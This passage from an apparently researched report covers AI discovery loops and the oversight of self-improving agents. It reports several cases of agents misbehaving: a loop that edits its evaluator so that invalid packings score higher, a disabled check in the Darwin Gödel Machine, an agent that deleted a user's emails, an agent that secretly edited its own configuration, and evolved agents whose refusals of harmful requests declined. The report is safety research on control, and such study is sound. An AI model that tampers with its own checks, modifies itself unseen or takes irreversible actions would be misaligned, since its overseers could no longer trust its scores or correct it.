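A circle packing or a matrix algorithm is itself the answer, so it needs no held-out test. A program meant for new inputs needs one because it may do worse on them, as some contest programs did on private tests.

Georgiev and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a complicated construction from a paper. After a few hundred rounds it succeeded and slightly improved on the construction, but it used tricks that happened to work well for small primes. To find constructions that work more widely, they scored programs on many large primes. They also found that programs generalized better when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small cases.

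### Did the loop cause it?

One experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows how much a hint can contribute. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is to leave out as many points as possible. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, far more when q is large. The next run immediately found sets that left out roughly that many, and it eventually matched the known result. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it.

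Another system may do equally well on the same formulation. Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The software company FICO says its conventional optimization solver did better than AlphaEvolve on several of the same problems, but FICO sells the solver, so this claim needs an outside check too. If the claim is right, much of the progress may come from writing these problems in a form that a solver can handle.

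A fair test would run the loop without the hints and compare it with independent sampling on the same budget, and with an intermediate program whose numerical settings have been tuned. Any advantage the loop still has is better evidence that the loop itself helps.

### Does it matter in use?

The 48-multiplication algorithm is usually a poor choice for multiplying a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) needs 204 other operations, mostly additions.

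| Method | Multiplications | Other operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen's method used twice | 49 | 198 | 247 |
| 48-multiplication algorithm | 48 | 204 | 252 |

The algorithm needs 16 fewer multiplications than the ordinary method but adds 156 other operations. It is faster only if a multiplication takes at least about ten times as long as an addition.

The comparison changes when each entry is an m × m block, because multiplying two blocks in the ordinary way takes 2m³ − m² operations, while adding them takes only m². The 48-multiplication algorithm then uses fewer operations than the ordinary method once the blocks are at least 6 × 6. It uses at most 2% fewer than applying Strassen's method twice, although the saving grows if the algorithm is applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. The count also excludes the time a computer spends moving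 data.

Rounding errors also matter. Dumas and colleagues' first rational version had an error bound that grows as n^2.628 with matrix size n. Their 2026 version reduces this to n^2.335 but uses somewhat more operations. It was also more accurate in most of their numerical experiments.

Google's engineering results come from real use but are much harder for outsiders to check. Google reports that AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a program for a basic operation on a chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google also reports that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google measured all three figures on its own systems, and no independent measurement appears to have been published.

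An outsider can at least check whether the first two figures are compatible. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time. Saving 19% of the kernel's time cuts the total time by 1% if the kernel originally took about 5% of the total, which is plausible. This shows only that the figures are consistent. For the scheduling rule, an auditor would need to compare the old and new rules on the same jobs.

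### A packing anyone can check

Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes a result that is far easier to verify. An agent built on Claude wrote a solver for packing circles in a square and found a better arrangement of 27 circles.

| | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Previous record, from 2011 | 2.685350025228 |
| New record | 2.685978684198 |
| Difference | 0.000628658970 (0.023%) |

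Anyone with the coordinates and radii can check that every circle lies within the walls and that none of the 351 pairs overlap beyond the permitted amount. Cognizant did this with a program that shares no code with the solver. The gain is more than 60,000 times the margin by which Hill Sampling beat the 26-circle record, so tiny differences in permitted overlap cannot explain it.

According to Cognizant, Packomania has accepted the arrangement as its new record. That is good evidence of novelty, although an old record may have lasted because few people tried to beat it. Sander's starting solver, for example, beat ten old entries before the model made any changes.

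The agent's solver searches over positions for the circles' centres. Once these are fixed, circles i and j do not overlap if rᵢ + rⱼ is at most the distance between their centres, so finding the largest radii is a linear problem that a computer can solve exactly. Cognizant says the agent did not copy a published implementation, but comparing code cannot show which ideas the model learned in training.

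The loop seems to have added little. Cognizant ran every version of the solver 50 times from different starting layouts. The first version, which cost $2.48, already reached the new record in five runs (10%). After about $12 of further self-improvement, the solver reached it in seven (14%). Cognizant presents this as a gain in reliability, but a difference of two runs could easily be luck.

The packing has no direct practical use. Cognizant argues that delivery routing and chip layout have a similar structure, but the experiment did not test either.

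### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work came from a discovery loop. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

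Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs in Lean. For the rest, readers have to follow the argument themselves. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. One contained a faulty argument, and the other two depended on a construction that the error invalidated. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

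Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has carefully checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

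Checking the rest will be slow, partly because some papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who saw that one of his favourite problems had supposedly been solved but could not understand the paper. Models also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who has helped evaluate AI-written proofs, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that some of these mistakes are ones you would not expect from anyone who understood the terms.

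Even a complete set of formal proofs would not show that the results are new, because the proof checker Lean tests only whether each step is valid. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten other results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians nevertheless recognized their own uncited arguments in the proofs.

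The importance of the October results is also uncertain. Infobae reports that several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspect the model posed them itself. A correct answer to such a question may be new only because nobody had asked it before.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of problems the model fails to solve. They can already do this for AlphaEvolve, because Georgiev and colleagues reported every problem they tried.

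## Keeping a run under control

Checking results at the end of a run is not enough, because some actions can't be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty manuscripts within a day, but an agent's messages can't be withdrawn once sent. Controlling a run means being able to know what it is doing, limit what it can affect, stop it, and restore an earlier state.

A single fault can defeat several of these controls at once. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was working in a user's real inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

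### What the loop can edit and reach

A check is dependable only if the thing it checks cannot alter it. When a loop can edit only candidate programs, the evaluator, the log and the spending limit can all serve as checks. If the loop can also edit its scaffold, any check inside the scaffold is no longer dependable, as the disabled check in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. The evaluator also has to be protected from candidate programs while they run.

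Access to networks and storage determines how far a mistake can spread. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran Hyperagents in containers (closed-off software environments) with no general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computation. Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel Gödel Machine without a network and let it read the host computer's files but not change them. They warn that access to production systems or outside storage could let unintended changes spread in ways that are hard to reverse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation did act on outside systems.

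Credentials need the same care. A program that packs circles doesn't need a password. The loop does need a key to pay for model calls, but the software that makes those calls can keep the key outside the container. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested for leaks by putting unique strings in credential files and searching for them in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and its tool log. Checking only the replies would miss a password that the agent left only in a log.

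### What persists, and who reads it

Anything the loop stores can affect every later round, so a stored error can do more damage than one that lasts a single round. Stored information may also change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing makes notes less accurate, and how an agent can turn a clumsy workaround into a habit. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that memory upkeep can change a statement's recorded source and permitted uses.

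Al-Tawaha and colleagues give an example from an office assistant. One email said employee A would receive £15,000 in severance, and another said employee B would receive £25,000. The assistant's memory merged the two amounts into a severance range for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which appears in neither email.

Readable records help a supervisor find such errors, but changes to a model's weights can't be recorded in a readable form. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues logged and published every prompt, tool call and code change from their Hyperagents runs. It is important to save these records during the run because repeating it would probably produce different programs.

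Someone still has to check the changes an agent makes to itself, even when those changes are easy to read. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. The file was plain text, but nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks.

### Several agents, and when to ask a person

Adding agents creates more to read and more routes by which an error can spread. Four agents that can all message one another form six pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. In systems such as CORAL, where agents build on one another's programs, deleting a faulty program leaves the copies and notes that other agents have made from it. Sheth and colleagues argue that agents that behave well individually can cause harm together. CORAL's experiments measured scores rather than safety, so they do not show how much harder four agents are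 to control than one.

Human approval works only for decisions that come up rarely. At five minutes each, reviewing 200 proposals takes nearly 17 hours, and reviewing the 25,600 candidates of a standard TTT-Discover run would take about 267 eight-hour days. Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of oversight, in which monitors that need little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to the layer above. In a discovery loop, human approval is most worth reserving for changes to the evaluator, new access to outside systems, and any use of the agent after the run, and the loop should wait if nobody answers.

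### One loop with four levels of freedom

The circle-packing loop illustrates how each new freedom given to a loop removes some of the checks on it. Each row of the table adds a freedom to those above it. The entries are inferred from how the parts work, and they assume that the loop cannot change the container or a copy of the original evaluator.

| The loop may also change | Checks that still hold | Checks that no longer hold |
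|---|---|---|
| The program | Geometry check, container, log, earlier tests of the agent | None |
| The scaffold | Geometry check, container, tests of the model alone | Logs and limits inside the scaffold, earlier tests of the whole agent |
| The evaluator | Copy of the original evaluator, container, tests of the model alone | The loop's own scores |
| The weights | Copy of the original evaluator, container | Earlier tests of the model |

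The evaluator still checks every packing. If a program turns out to be faulty, the supervisor deletes it and its descendants, and the rest of the archive remains usable.

When a run can edit its own scaffold, the geometry check still works because it depends only on the packing. A spending limit in the scaffold's code is no longer guaranteed to hold, so the supervisor has to enforce it from outside the scaffold. Restoring the old code doesn't fully undo a rejected change, because notes written by the rejected version would still enter later prompts.

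**Evaluator.** Suppose the loop edits the evaluator to let two circles overlap by 0.02. Each radius in a five-by-five grid can then grow from 0.1 to 0.108. The grid scores 25 × 0.108 = 2.70, above the record of about 2.636, even though the packing is invalid. Rescoring the archive with the original evaluator exposes the error. Systems that change their evaluators on purpose, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also need this kind of outside check.

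When a run updates the model's weights, the original evaluator can still judge every packing, but earlier tests of the model's behaviour no longer apply. Undoing an update requires restoring the old weights and removing the updated model's entries from the archive.

Anyone can verify the final packing at all four levels. That check says nothing about what else the agent has learned to do.

### Does safe behaviour decline as agents change?

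In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to an agent's memory, workflow, tools and weights. In the memory experiment, a coding agent with fixed weights worked through software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before the experiment to 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt.

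The workflow experiment is the closest to a discovery loop. A tree search spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organize model calls on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them. It refused 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 36.3% for the original single call. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful. The search never measured refusals, so its scores could not have shown the decline.

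In a test of tool reuse, agents received an ordinary task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. Averaged over eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases. The test had no baseline from agents that could not save tools, so it shows that unsafe behavior was common but not how much tool reuse added to it.

Weight changes lowered safety in every model trained on data it had generated itself. In the two models that Shao and colleagues followed closely, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. The decline was more sudden in a memory experiment, where a simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to offer refunds too freely, and its safety had collapsed. Testing every hundredth round would not have caught the change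 until round 100.

Later studies isolate the causes better. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models with fixed weights collect lessons from harmless web and household tasks. Unsafe behaviour then rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. To check whether longer prompts caused the rise, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful browser tasks with the lessons, 38% with the extra instructions and 37% with neither, so the content of the lessons mattered.

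Some of the increase reflects greater skill rather than lost caution. Zhao and colleagues examined household tasks whose outcomes had changed from safe to unsafe, and attributed 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model, mainly to better-formatted output. In these cases, the agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful task because it wrote its commands incorrectly.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory rules or tools with copies that could not. In the main results, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged copies failed none, but an automated search had looked for tests that would separate the two in this way. Across all the tasks the search tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts and the unchanged copies failed 833. This comparison is fairer, although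 the search also steered these tasks towards failure.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Harmful browser tasks done | 17% | 23% |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Safety failures | 24.3% | 32.2% |

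Failures can become more frequent during a run for reasons other than memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, sent as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers put the same questions to agents using copies of the memory saved at different times, and compared their answers with those of an agent without memory. Violations caused by memory still increased as the memory accumulated more material.

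Simple remedies helped only partly. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also made agents refuse harmless tasks. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did much worse when the fault was in a tool, because the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool's code causes harm.

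Most of these tests involve harmful requests or private data, which never come up in a circle-packing run. The tests matter more for a loop that handles real accounts, or for an agent that someone uses for other tasks after the run.

### Why a faulty program can keep running

Finding a fault does not automatically stop the program that contains it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their loops improved programs that check whether a user may take an action. The starting program looked up the user's permission every time. The loop found versions that passed every test and saved money by storing the answer and looking it up again only when the user's access token changed.

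The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on a grant from somebody else. Withdrawing that grant did not change the token, so a program with a stored answer kept acting without permission. The loop was still ranking programs by their scores from before the change. In 22 of 48 runs, an unsafe program remained its top choice through round 100, even though the archive in each of those runs contained a correct program.

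When the loop retested its archive, none of the 48 programs selected after 60 rounds was unsafe on the main tests. On a separate set of tests, three were unsafe, compared with 25 when the loop kept its old scores. In another experiment, retesting only the program chosen for editing left 22 of 72 runs with an unsafe program in use. Retesting the program chosen to run reduced that to zero on the main tests.

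The same problem can also arise without a change in the rules. Many loops keep the current program when every new proposal fails. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposals failed, so the loop kept the unsafe program running. Going back to the starting program restored safety in all 14.

Repairs also worked better when models edited the starting program instead of the failed version. After six rounds of repair on the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe when models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the starting program. The size of this advantage depended on which model made the edits.

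Loops that fully tested each program, or returned to an earlier one that passed current tests, still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. But the experiments began with correct programs and reliable tests. A loop without a correct program to return to would have to pause.

### Does open-ended search conflict with control?

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that there is a basic tension between creativity and control. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that encourage invention but doesn't specify what gets invented. The paper compares this role to regulating an economy. Tight rules may prevent harmful inventions but may also block the unexpected steps that lead to useful ones.

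Sheth and colleagues make part of the argument formal. They call a system open-ended if its products remain both new to an observer and possible to learn from. Let Mₜ be what the observer knows at time t, let A be a product, and let L be the error in predicting it. Novelty means that for every later time t′ there is a still later time t* at which

E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)].

If knowledge is fixed at time t, some future product will always be harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety assessment made at one time may not cover later products.

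This definition concerns the content of the products, but control also depends on their effects. A loop could produce ever more surprising packings inside a container without affecting anything outside it. This objection is weaker when people use the products, because new code for a chip or a new drug candidate has to leave the container to be useful, and an unexpected property can then do harm. Most of the loops described here also pursue a fixed score, so they are not open-ended in the full sense.

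Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed biological evidence on whether people can control what evolution has produced. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and instead propose experiments, such as copying a search partway through and measuring how far the copies diverge.

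### Are loops with frozen models easier to govern?

The argument for using frozen models is that their weights don't change after testing, a supervisor can read and reverse each change to the code, and a fixed evaluator makes results comparable across rounds.

Zhao and colleagues' results are the most serious challenge to relying on fixed components to control a run. All seven of their models became less safe even though their weights were frozen. A model's behaviour can change without any change to its weights because it also depends on what the scaffold puts in the prompt. Fixed tests can also become outdated, as they did in the permission experiments.

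Changes to a written memory are still easier to reverse than changes to weights. A supervisor can delete a single harmful lesson from the memory, whereas further training is a less precise way to correct weights. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the rate before self-training. Reloading the original weights would restore the old behaviour but lose everything the model had learned.

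### Should limits come before scale?

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sheth and colleagues similarly argue that developers should study the risks of open-ended agents before wide deployment, while failures still do little harm. They acknowledge the worry that too much caution could delay useful science, but reply that early analysis can prevent a harsher reaction after an accident.

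Researchers may not be able to settle every safety question in advance. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that they should develop safety and open-endedness together, because the solutions may depend on how the system works. Self-improving agents add to the difficulty because the run changes the system that the safety case describes. The programs in the permission experiments had passed every initial test before the rules changed.

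A safety case can allow for this if it relies on limits that the loop cannot change and states when it expires. It would list what the loop may edit, what the container blocks, which events require new tests, and what runs if every candidate fails. For a circle-packing loop that edits only programs, one safety case could cover the whole run. If the loop also updates the model's weights, the parts of the safety case that rely on the model's behaviour need new evidence after every update.
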